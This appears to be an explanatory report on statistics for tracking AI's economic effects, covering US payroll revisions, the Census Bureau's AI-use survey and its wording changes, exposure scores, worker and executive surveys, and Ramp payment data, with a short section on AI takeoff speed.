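# Statistics for tracking AI's economic effects in real time

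## What is being measured, and how an economic statistic is made

People and firms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems and pay for them. Some jobs disappear while others change or are created, and the economy may produce more, or the same amount with less work. Statistical agencies, payroll and payment companies, pollsters and AI developers each publish figures on some part of this. When published, some of these figures are less than a month old and others are about two years old, and estimates of even simple quantities differ. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's review for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, compares estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025, which range from 9 percent to 78 percent.

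### Adoption, intensity and effect

Much of that spread comes from how the question was worded. The 78 percent figure is from a survey of senior executives that counted robots and autonomous vehicles as AI alongside language models, while the Census Bureau's business survey for most of 2025 counted only AI that firms used in producing goods and services. Even a perfectly worded question about use would leave out most of the footprint, because use is only one of three quantities people mean when they ask about AI's impact.

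The adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who use AI at all. Intensity of use is how much they use it, measured in hours, tasks, spending or computation. The effect is whatever changes as a result, such as output, hiring or wages. A law office where one clerk tries a chatbot once a fortnight counts as one adopter, and so does a software company whose AI agents write most of its code. The studies that Goldschlag collects show how much the three measures can differ. In late 2024 about 27 percent of US workers had used generative AI at work in the past week, but the time it saved came to only 1.4 percent of work hours. In the executives' survey, around nine firms in ten reported no effect of AI on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Once nearly every firm uses AI, the adoption rate can hardly rise, even if each firm uses ten times as much AI as a year earlier.

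An AI adoption rate also depends on how firms are weighted. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each in proportion to its workers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*, which count private employers by their unemployment-insurance accounts, those with fewer than ten workers make up 73 percent of employers and hold 10 percent of the jobs, while those with a thousand or more make up 0.2 percent and hold 29 percent of the jobs. If every employer in the largest group adopted AI and no others did, the firm-weighted rate would be 0.2 percent and the employment-weighted rate 29 percent.

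### Takeoff, and why early figures matter

People who expect AI to change the economy over thirty years can wait for careful figures, so much of the interest in quick ones comes from people who think the change could be far faster. An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds itself up and changes the world quickly, and a fast takeoff happens over months, not decades. The argument for a takeoff is that once AI systems can design better AI systems, each generation helps to build the next in a feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "intelligence explosion" for the result if progress then becomes very fast. The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

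The speed of an AI takeoff can be defined in several ways. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose definition appears in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, uses world output. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Its author estimated that, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100, there is a roughly 10 percent chance that this takes less than three months and a roughly 25 percent chance that it takes less than a year, but warned that these numbers were not robust.

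An AI takeoff could happen across the wider economy, with firms buying more AI, workers handing over more tasks and output growing faster from year to year. Or it could happen first inside AI companies, with developers using their systems for AI research and capabilities rising before most customers have changed anything. Counts of sales, jobs and output are much better suited to tracking the wider economy than a few research departments.

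Early notice would give people time to prepare. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that governments and others would have to deal with the resulting problems far faster than human institutions are designed to act. It also argues that some remedies, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand.

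### From event to published figure

An event becomes a statistic in stages, which are easiest to see in a single example, the number of jobs the US economy added in September 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Department of Labor, estimates this number from its monthly payroll survey, which covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and roughly 26 percent of all employees on nonfarm payrolls.

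Every figure has a reference period, the stretch of time it describes. For this survey, it is the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. A worker laid off on 28 September still counts as employed in the September figure, and the loss first appears in October's. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025), collecting data for the first estimate takes 10 to 16 days, with a cut-off on the last Friday of the month. In 2024 only about 60 percent of the survey's active participants reported in time for that cut-off. By the second estimate 89 percent had, and by the third 91 percent.

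BLS turns the reports into a national total by weighting them so that the sample matches the population of employers and by removing ordinary seasonal swings. It also adds a modelled allowance for firms that have just opened, which are not yet in the sample, and for firms that have closed, which seldom report closing. BLS fits this model to past patterns, and it usually improves the first estimate. But the Congressional Research Service notes that it can make the estimate worse when the economy is changing rapidly in either direction. The model could therefore make estimates worse during a takeoff.

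BLS published its first estimate on 2 October, about three weeks after the reference period. It reported a gain of 29,000 jobs (PBS News, *Disappointing 29,000 jobs added in September as unemployment ticks up*, 2026). BLS revises its estimates as fuller data arrive. It raised the gain to 60,000 on 6 November (Cameron, *Trump gets major jobs report boost after midterms rattle markets*, 2026), then cut it to 3,000 on 4 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000*, 2026).

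These revisions were not unusual. Since 2003 the first and third estimates have differed by 51,000 on average. The sampling error is larger, and BLS puts the standard error for a one-month change at about 74,000. All three September figures lie within one standard error of zero, so a reader could not tell from any of them whether employment had risen or fallen that month. Revisions can be far bigger when the economy changes suddenly. BLS lowered its first figure for March 2020, when the pandemic struck, by 672,000.

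Once a year, BLS makes a further correction, replacing its survey estimate for March with a near-complete count from employers' unemployment-insurance filings and adjusting the surrounding months to fit. This benchmark revision lowered the job count by 598,000 for March 2024 and by 861,000 for March 2025. The preliminary cut for March 2026 is much smaller, at 79,000, and Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, suggests that lower immigration may be part of the reason. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) found no clear change in the pattern of revisions in recent years, so the large cuts do not seem to mean that the survey has broken down. September 2026 falls in the year to March 2027, so on the usual timetable BLS will use the insurance filings to correct that month's estimate in February 2028, about seventeen months later.

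A series can come out every quarter and still describe a period that ended many months ago. The publication lag is the time from the end of the reference period to the release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calendar for October 2026 listed new releases of payrolls for September, a quarterly series on growing and shrinking businesses for January to March, and consumer spending for the whole of 2025, which had ended ten months earlier.

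### Four kinds of source

Only surveys, like the one behind the payroll figure, let statisticians ask people new questions, so they are the usual way to learn whether a firm uses AI and for what. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the error from nonresponse, because the firms that answer may differ from those that do not. The share of selected employers that provide data for the payroll survey fell from about 58 percent before 2020 to 43 percent in 2024, and only 10 to 15 percent respond to the Census Bureau's business survey. People may also answer questions about AI incorrectly because some do not know that the software they use has AI built into it.

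Administrative records exist because a law or programme requires them. Nearly all US employers must file unemployment-insurance reports, so the resulting count is almost complete and has no sampling error. However, it comes out late. In late August 2026, Berger (2026) pointed out in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that the payroll survey already reached July, while the count from tax filings stopped at December 2025. The forms also collect only what the programme needs. They record employment and pay but not why these change, and in most states they omit occupation.

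Private companies hold transaction records that can be both large and quickly available. ADP processes payrolls, Ramp handles company expenses, and Lightcast gathers job advertisements. Files this big let researchers study groups too small for the government's monthly household survey, such as programmers aged 22 to 25. But a company's customers are not a random sample of the economy, and adding more records does not fix this. A million payrolls from one type of employer can be used to measure that type very precisely, but they may not represent other employers.

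Only AI developers have logs of what people do with their systems. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published analyses of these logs. The logs avoid the errors of memory and self-report, but each set covers only one developer's users, and the developer decides what to release and when. It might publish flattering results and withhold awkward ones, or stop releasing anything. Goldschlag points out that firms that supply private data have different incentives from statistical agencies, and that any of them may decide a public series is no longer worth publishing.

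### Exposure scores and O\*NET

Most of the sources that count jobs contain nothing about AI. To connect the two, researchers use exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could do, or is doing, an occupation's tasks. Nearly all of these scores rest on O\*NET, a catalogue sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes occupations by their tasks. The current version lists 923 occupations and 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

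The most widely used scores date from 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need further software or the ability to process images, and 0 if neither would suffice. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, which some researchers weight by the time each task takes. For example, a job with half its time spent on tasks scoring 1, 30 percent on tasks scoring 0.5, and the rest on tasks scoring 0 would have a time-weighted exposure score of 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

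The weight of one half is a convention. The same job scores 0.5 if software that nobody has built yet gets no credit, and 0.8 if it gets full credit. Mouchel and colleagues re-rated every task with seven newer models and found that most of the disagreement with the 2023 scores lay in this middle category. Their index, calibrated to usage data, counted fewer exposed workers than the older one at a weight of one half, but more when they counted only what a model can do alone. They argue that data can't settle which weight is right, because the choice is about how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

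Scores built on usage logs avoid only some of this guesswork. In Anthropic's measure, a task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the sampled traffic of Claude, the company's AI model, and if the 2023 ratings gave it at least one half. A task that GPT-4 had rated 0 would therefore stay at zero however heavily people used Claude for it, which seriously limits the measure's usefulness for detecting new abilities. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a hybrid score of this type cannot serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. The scores are also hard to apply to other countries, because O\*NET describes American jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the example of an IT developer, whose work in India may differ substantially from the same job in the United States.

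### Why a fall in exposed jobs is not proof

Suppose the number of programmers falls by 5 percent in a year while the number of electricians holds steady. Programmers have high AI exposure scores and electricians have low ones, but these data don't establish that AI caused the difference, since they don't record whether the employers who cut programmers used any AI. The scores describe a job's tasks, and jobs with similar tasks have other things in common. For example, many exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home, and one study in Goldschlag's review found that work-from-home policies predicted declines in early-career hiring more robustly than AI adoption did.

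Timing is also a problem for the simple reading. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the decline to before November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot, and a separate analysis of job advertisements found the same. AI may still have deepened the decline later, but to show that, a researcher would have to separate AI's effect from whatever started the decline.

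Asking employers why they cut jobs has failed before as a way to measure the causes of job losses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) notes that from 2004 to 2011 employers who made mass layoffs attributed about 11,000 job losses a year to the movement of work abroad. Later studies of trade linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year. Much of the gap arises because the two numbers measure slightly different things. A factory that lost its customers to a foreign rival had not moved any work abroad, so its owner had no reason to report that it had. Similarly, a firm that never uses AI can shrink because a competitor uses it well. Employers may also misreport their reasons, citing AI to look innovative when sales are weak or playing it down to avoid opposition from staff.

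The Congressional Research Service concludes that tracking AI's effect requires measuring how employers adopt it, how it changes what workers do, and how employment changes by occupation. The monthly payroll figure, the fastest of the major official job counts, measures none of these because it sorts jobs by the employer's industry, not by the work people do.

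## The Census Bureau's survey of business AI use

The US Census Bureau asks employers every two weeks whether they have used AI. It added the AI questions in September 2023 to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a short online questionnaire about business conditions. In the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent of employers had used AI. The Bureau published that figure on 22 October, 18 days later, a slightly shorter lag than that of the monthly payroll report.

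### How the survey works

Each year the Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses and divides them into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, after which the Bureau replaces the whole sample. The questionnaire has 24 questions, which take about nine minutes to answer according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Between November 2025 and February 2026, about 117,000 of the 1.2 million businesses replied, or roughly 10 percent, with about 19,500 replies per round.

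The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the drawbacks of the survey's speed. Each round closes at midnight on a Sunday, and the Bureau discards any later replies. It does not edit answers to the regular questions, so if a business misreads one, its mistaken answer stays in the data. Because late replies are never counted, the survey has no fuller second estimate, unlike the payroll figures.

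The Bureau drew its sample for July 2025 to July 2026 from its 2023 business register and used later records only to remove businesses that had closed or fell outside the survey's scope, so a firm founded in 2024 could not be selected. The survey also leaves out farms, public administration, religious organisations and anyone who runs a business without employees. The adoption rate therefore misses very young companies built around AI and people who work alone with AI agents in place of staff, two groups that might use AI heavily.

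### How the Bureau weights the replies

Nine in ten businesses don't answer the survey, so the published rate depends on how the Bureau weights the replies it gets. It first groups the businesses in a panel by state and size (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more). If it contacted 1,000 Ohio businesses with 20 or more employees and 80 replied, it would multiply the weight of each reply by 1,000/80, or 12.5. Then it regroups the replies by sector and size across the country. If finance businesses in the top size class still carried only 90 percent of the weight they should, it would multiply their weights again by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A reply from an Ohio finance business of that size would end up with about 13.9 times its original weight. A single step using state, sector and size together would be more exact, but many of the groups would then have fewer than ten replies.

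The top size class groups firms of 25 people with firms of 25,000. If the biggest companies reply less often than others in this class, firms with a few dozen workers get more of the weight. This has little effect on the headline rate, which counts each firm equally, because firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9 percent of US firms, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by TechInformed, a technology news site. If half of their weight went to firms with 20 to 49 employees, whose adoption rate is about 17 percentage points lower, the national rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the same 0.9 percent of firms account for 56.2 percent of jobs, so an employment-weighted rate depends heavily on whether the large companies that reply are typical of large companies overall.

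Weighting responses by state, sector and size cannot correct for AI users being more or less willing to answer than other businesses. Suppose that 20 percent of employers use AI, and that 12 percent of users reply but 9.5 percent of non-users do. The overall response rate would be 10 percent, about what the Bureau gets, and the survey would put adoption at 24 percent. Nobody knows whether the real bias is this large, or whether it raises or lowers the estimate. A constant bias would distort the level of adoption much more than the trend, but the bias might change if AI changed how businesses handle their email.

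### Two breaks in late 2025

The Bureau has asked its main AI question in three forms. Willison (2026) reproduces the wording of each in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The results below for the first form come from *AI and Employment*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026). Results for the other two come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied.

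| What the Bureau asked about | When it collected the answers | First result | Last or latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to early October 2025 | 3.7% | about 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | from 19 October 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% |

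The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the original question was about production and left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements should have answered no under that wording, since the chatbot did not help make furniture, but yes under the second wording.

The change of wording coincided with a gap in the data. A lapse in federal funding shut down much of the government from 1 October to 13 November 2025, and the Bureau missed three survey rounds and did not try to recover them. It published the last round before the gap on 20 November, six weeks late. When collection resumed on 17 November, the Bureau was using the new question, so the old and new series do not overlap.

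The earlier trend gives a rough estimate of how much of the jump was real. Under the old wording, adoption had risen by about a quarter of a percentage point per month over two years. At that pace, it would have risen about half a point in the eight weeks between the last old result and the first new one, but the measured rise was more than seven points. Nearly all of the rest must come from the broader question. Joining the two series would therefore make adoption appear to almost double during a government shutdown.

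### How large a change is real

For a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who say yes and n is the number of replies. With an adoption rate of 25 percent and 20,000 replies, this is √(0.25 × 0.75/20,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. The Bureau uses 90 percent confidence intervals, so the margin of error is 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.5 points, which gives a range from 24.5 to 25.5 percent.

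The measured change between two rounds includes the errors of both. Successive rounds go to different businesses, so the errors are independent and the standard error of the change is √2 × 0.31, or about 0.43 points. By this calculation, a change of less than 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

The true threshold is higher because BTOS is not a simple random sample. Some replies carry much more weight than others, which makes the estimate less stable. To account for this, the Census Bureau splits the replies into ten groups, recalculates each estimate with one group left out at a time, and calculates the standard error from how much the ten results differ. In an example from the Bureau's methodology, an estimate of 50 percent has a standard error of 0.5 points. The formula for a simple random sample would give 0.35 points with 20,000 replies, so the error in the example is about 1.4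 times as large.

The illustration may only be a convenient round number, but the published series gives a similar result. The 23 changes between successive rounds from November 2025 to early October 2026 had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, again about 1.4 times the figure from the simple formula (about 0.41). So a sensible rule is to ignore any change between successive rounds of less than about one point. Only three of the 23 changes were larger than that.

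The largest of the three changes was a fall from 18.9 to 17.5 percent in the two weeks ending 8 February 2026. It is unlikely that one in fourteen businesses using AI stopped in that time. That round was the first after the Bureau removed a long set of extra AI questions, which may have changed who replied. The panel surveyed in that round may also contain fewer AI users than the others, since the rate dipped slightly when the Bureau surveyed it again in the spring.

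Averaging six rounds at a time removes most of these problems, since each average covers all six panels and more than 100,000 replies. The Kent Applied figures give averages of 17.9 percent for the 12 weeks to late January 2026, 18.9 percent to mid-April, 20.8 percent to mid-July and 23.3 percent to early October. The gains between periods were 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points, so adoption was speeding up during 2026, which is hard to see in the fortnightly figures. The last average comes from a new sample of businesses, but the rate rose only from 21.5 to 21.8 percent when the Bureau switched samples in July.

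Figures for smaller groups are much noisier. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI adoption among companies with 250 or more employees fell from about 14 percent to about 12 percent over the summer. If such companies reply at the same rate as others, only about 175 of the 19,500 replies in each round come from them. The margin of error is then about 4 points for a single round and nearly 2 points for a six-round average. The Bureau had also replaced its entire sample on 14 July, so the later averages mixed two sets of companies. Sampling alone could easily have produced the fall. Willison's update of the chart shows that, under the broader question, the six-round average for these companies rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

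### The "Super Intelligence" wording

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies had not done so by December. The Census Bureau complied on 19 October, when it began asking whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by a note in brackets that this was formerly called artificial intelligence or AI.

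This might change the answers in two ways. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a manager who knows that meaning and misses the note might answer no. The examples in the question have also changed, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to uses such as data analysis, marketing, coding and customer service, which might remind people of software they had forgotten to count. The first effect would lower the rate and the second would raise it, and the published results cannot separate them.

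In the first round under the new wording, 24.2 percent said yes, and in the second, 25.0 percent did. The fall from 24.6 to 24.2 percent is well within the noise. A better test is to compare each panel with its own answers 12 weeks earlier, when the question was still about AI. The share saying yes rose 2.4 points in the first panel, from 21.8 percent, and 2.6 points in the second, from 22.4 percent. Both gains are close to the average of 2.5 points over the preceding 12 weeks. The new wording has therefore had no visible effect on the share who say yes, though two rounds are too few to rule out an effect of a point or so.

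The new name may have had more effect on the share of businesses that do not know whether they use AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), this share rose after the change and reached 13.9 percent. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, and other explanations are plausible, such as the spread of software with AI built in. The Bureau keeps "do not know" answers in the denominator of the headline rate. If 25 percent say yes and about 14 percent do not know, the true adoption rate could be anywhere between 25 and 39 percent, a range far wider than any margin of error from sampling.

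### What firms use AI for

The regular question covers only whether a business uses AI. The Bureau has twice added a supplement with more detailed questions for all six panels, from December 2023 to February 2024 and from November 2025 to February 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) describes two rounds of tests of how people understood the second supplement's questions, which ended five months before it went out. The Bureau published the second supplement's results on 23 April 2026, about ten weeks after the last replies came in.

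The main analysis, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used it. The difference between counting firms and counting workers is one reason other surveys report higher figures than BTOS, such as the 41 percent of workers that a Federal Reserve note (2026) compares with the BTOS figure.

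Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Production and distribution were among the least common. Workers used AI for some of their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used AI as a business. Bonney and colleagues conclude that staff sometimes start using AI without any formal decision by the firm to adopt it. A manager who knows only of official projects would then answer no to the regular question, and the adoption rate would leave out the staff's use.

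The supplement also covered how AI affects people's work. Among firms that used AI, 44 percent said it supplemented work an employee already did, 10 percent said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it did something nobody had done before. Bonney and colleagues also report that 66 percent used AI solely to augment tasks. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 44 percent unless they counted only the firms that reported some effect on tasks.

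Tabarrok compares the two supplements and finds that, among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, the share that had replaced "a large number" rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent, and the share that had replaced a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent. Only about one employer in 800 had replaced a large number, since 18 percent of employers used AI, a tenth of those had replaced tasks with it, and 7.1 percent of that tenth had replaced a large number. This would be one of the most useful numbers to follow in an AI takeoff, but the Bureau has collected it only twice, two years apart.

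### What firms report about jobs

Both supplements included a question on how AI had affected the business's total employment in the previous six months. In the first, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. In the second, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change. These must be shares of the firms that used AI, because the two figures in the first supplement add up to 5.4 percent, and only about 5 percent of all firms used AI at the time. On that basis, about one employer in 280 had cut jobs because of AI by early 2026.

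The two groups of firms are too different to show whether AI's effect on jobs shrank as adoption grew. The first group was early adopters that used AI to produce goods or services, while the second included any firm that used it for anything, even just writing emails. Adding many light users would lower the share that reported a change even if the effect on the original users had grown. The answers also give only the direction of the change, not its size, so a firm that lost one job to AI counts the same as one that lost a thousand. Weighting by employment, which Tabarrok says gives essentially the same result, accounts for the size of the firm but not the size of the cut.

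In the second supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more business functions, or investing more in it, were more likely to report a fall in employment. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers controlled for those two factors. This is a correlation at a single point in time, and firms that use AI in more functions may differ in other ways. If the link is causal, job losses would grow as firms moved from occasional to deeper use, but the adoption rate would barely reflect that shift.

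### Whether firms foresee their own adoption

Businesses also report in BTOS whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If their answers were accurate, this would be the only part of the survey to give advance warning of changes in AI use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US gross domestic product, tested their accuracy in a July 2026 working paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by comparing the expected rate of AI use with the actual rate six months later. TechInformed summarises the results.

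At first, firms overestimated how fast their use of AI would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, 3.7 percent of firms used AI, and their answers implied that this share would grow by more than a quarter within six months, to about 4.6 percent. It grew by 14 percent, to about 4.2 percent. For a time after that, adoption grew faster than firms expected. By the end of 2025, their expectations were close to the outcome, with just over 20 percent expecting to use AI and just over 21 percent using it in the second quarter of 2026. The BEA researchers think firms may have been learning to judge where AI was useful to them, but say a longer series is needed to confirm this.

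Later forecasts were less accurate. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the share of businesses that expected to be using AI within six months stayed between 20 and 23 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, but by early October, 24.6 percent were already using it. Firms had again underestimated their own adoption just as it was speeding up, which is when an accurate forecast would be most useful. Even at the end of 2025, when the national totals matched well, firms in finance and professional services, two of the sectors that use AI most, had expected less growth than occurred.

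The expected and actual national rates of AI use can match even when individual firms predict poorly. If 3 percent of firms planned to start using AI but didn't, and another 3 percent started without planning to, the errors would cancel out.

### The slower annual surveys

The Census Bureau also runs larger annual surveys. One of them, the Annual Business Survey, is mandatory, so it suffers much less from nonresponse than BTOS does. In 2018 it covered 850,000 firms and included questions about five technologies, among them machine learning, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. McElheran's *AI Adoption in America* found that fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of the five, or just over 18 percent when weighted by employment. The gap between firm-weighted and employment-weighted adoption was already wide years before ChatGPT. BTOS began at 3.7 percent in 2023, below the 2018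 figure in some readings, because the Bureau asked about a different set of technologies, not because firms had given up AI.

The annual survey is better suited to studying why firms adopt AI and what happens to them afterwards. The 2019 edition asked firms that used AI about their motives from 2016 to 2018, and the BEA paper compares those motives with how each industry later performed. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where firms had more often wanted to expand their range of goods or services. In industries where firms had more often wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output did not fall by a statistically significant amount, although these industries used more capital and bought fewer outside services. The BEA researchers warn that the data are coarse and some of the results may not hold up. The data are also old, so in the summer of 2026 economists were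 still studying the effects of decisions that firms had made before generative AI was on sale.

The Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older annual surveys in 2024, is also mandatory. The Bureau uses it to collect firms' revenue, payroll, operating expenses and capital spending. These are amounts of money, so they can keep rising after the adoption rate has levelled off. But each edition covers a full calendar year, and the Bureau starts collecting data only after that year ends, so firms would first report a surge in spending that began in January at least twelve months later.

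## Worker surveys, executive surveys and payment records

At the end of 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers said they used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 percent of the workforce worked at firms whose executives reported some use of AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), treats the three figures as measures of different things. Allen considers the Census rate the best estimate of how many businesses use AI and the worker survey the best estimate of how many workers do. The executives' figure is an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work.

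### Asking workers

The 41 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run online among Americans aged 18 to 64. They have asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who joined online and earn a small payment for each survey. The survey company invites people so that the sample resembles the population in age, education, income and region, and about 5,000 reply within two weeks. The researchers then weight the responses to match the government's monthly household survey.

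People who sign up for online surveys may be keener on new software than others of the same age and education. But the survey matches official figures on hours, earnings and working from home, none of which the researchers used to select the sample. More relevantly, its estimate of ChatGPT use is close to one from a survey that picked addresses at random and included people without internet access.

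The share of workers using generative AI rose from 31.0 percent in November 2024 to 40.7 percent a year later and 45.2 percent in May 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported the May figure on 13 July, within two months. Each survey round includes about 3,500 workers, so the change between rounds has a margin of error of roughly two points. The 1.8-point gain from February to May 2026 could therefore be chance, but the ten-point gain over the year to May is too large to be explained that way.

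Each quarter, the polling company Gallup surveys a larger sample, which included 23,717 employees in February 2026. It counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, which is a generous standard. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that the rate rose from 46 percent in late 2025 to 50 percent in February, and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports 52 percent for the second quarter. The Pew Research Center's figure, as quoted by the marketing website Digital Applied (2026), is only 21 percent, and the gap is far too large to be sampling error.

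### Asking executives

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks to get busy executives to reply. On average across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI. The American data come from a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which received 1,032 answers to its AI questions in November 2025. As of April 2026, the bank had asked those questions only once, so the American data can't show how AI use is changing over time.

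The executives also expected AI to raise output at their firms by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, which fits their separate forecast of a 1.4 percent gain in productivity. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Executives know more about their firms' plans, but they are forecasting much larger changes than most of them have seen so far.

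### Payment records

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption among its customers. It counts a business as an adopter if the business paid for an AI product or service that month, and identifies these payments from merchant names and the individual lines on receipts and bills. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. The share of adopters rose from 46.6 percent at the end of 2025 to 55.9 percent in September 2026 and 56.8 percent in October. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported the October figure on 11 November, a lag of 11 days, which is a week shorter than the Census survey's.

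Ramp acknowledges that its customers are larger, faster-growing and more open to technology than most US businesses. Fortune magazine puts Ramp's share of the US business card market at about 1.5 percent.

Reweighting Ramp's data by size or industry would not solve the problem, because Ramp's customers evidently differ from other firms in ways that size and industry do not capture. Even among its small businesses, 50.0 percent paid for AI in September, about twice the Census rate for firms of all sizes. In accommodation and food services, the figure was 33.0 percent, while the Census rate for that industry was 8 percent at the end of 2025. Growth since then explains little of the gap, because the national Census rate rose by only about a third over the same months.

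Ramp's definition is also stricter in that it leaves out free tools and employees' personal accounts. The share of Ramp's customers that use AI must therefore be higher than the share that pay for it, so these customers are even less typical of businesses generally than the published rate suggests. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, summarised the index as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI, although the figure applies only to businesses on Ramp.

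In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp blamed the gap between its adoption figures and the Census Bureau's on the bureau's original question, which asked about production. The criticism was fair, but the new wording closed only part of the gap. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) still shows AI adoption at 50.4 percent among its customers in March 2026, compared with the government's 18.9 percent.

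| Source | What the rate counts | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | 25.0% (November) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.7% | 45.2% (May) |
| Gallup | Workers who use AI at least a few times a year | 46% | 52% (second quarter) |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey | Workers at firms that use any of several AI technologies | 78% | not repeated by April |
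| Ramp | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | 46.6% | 56.8% (October) |

### How one economy can have several adoption rates

Imagine an economy of 1,000 firms and 40,000 workers in which larger firms are more likely to use AI.

| Firm size | Firms | Workers per firm | Firms using AI | Workers at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 10 | 135 | 1,350 |
| Medium | 90 | 100 | 36 | 3,600 |
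| Large | 10 | 2,200 | 9 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 180 | 24,750 |

Three different rates of AI use can be correct at once. The firm-weighted rate is 180/1,000, or 18 percent. The employment-weighted rate is 24,750/40,000, or about 62 percent. If half the workers at the firms using AI use it themselves, a perfect survey of workers would give about 31 percent.

The three rates also respond differently to the same event. If the last large firm not using AI adopted it, the firm-weighted rate would rise by 0.1 points and the employment-weighted rate by 5.5 points. The worker rate would not change until that firm's staff began using it.

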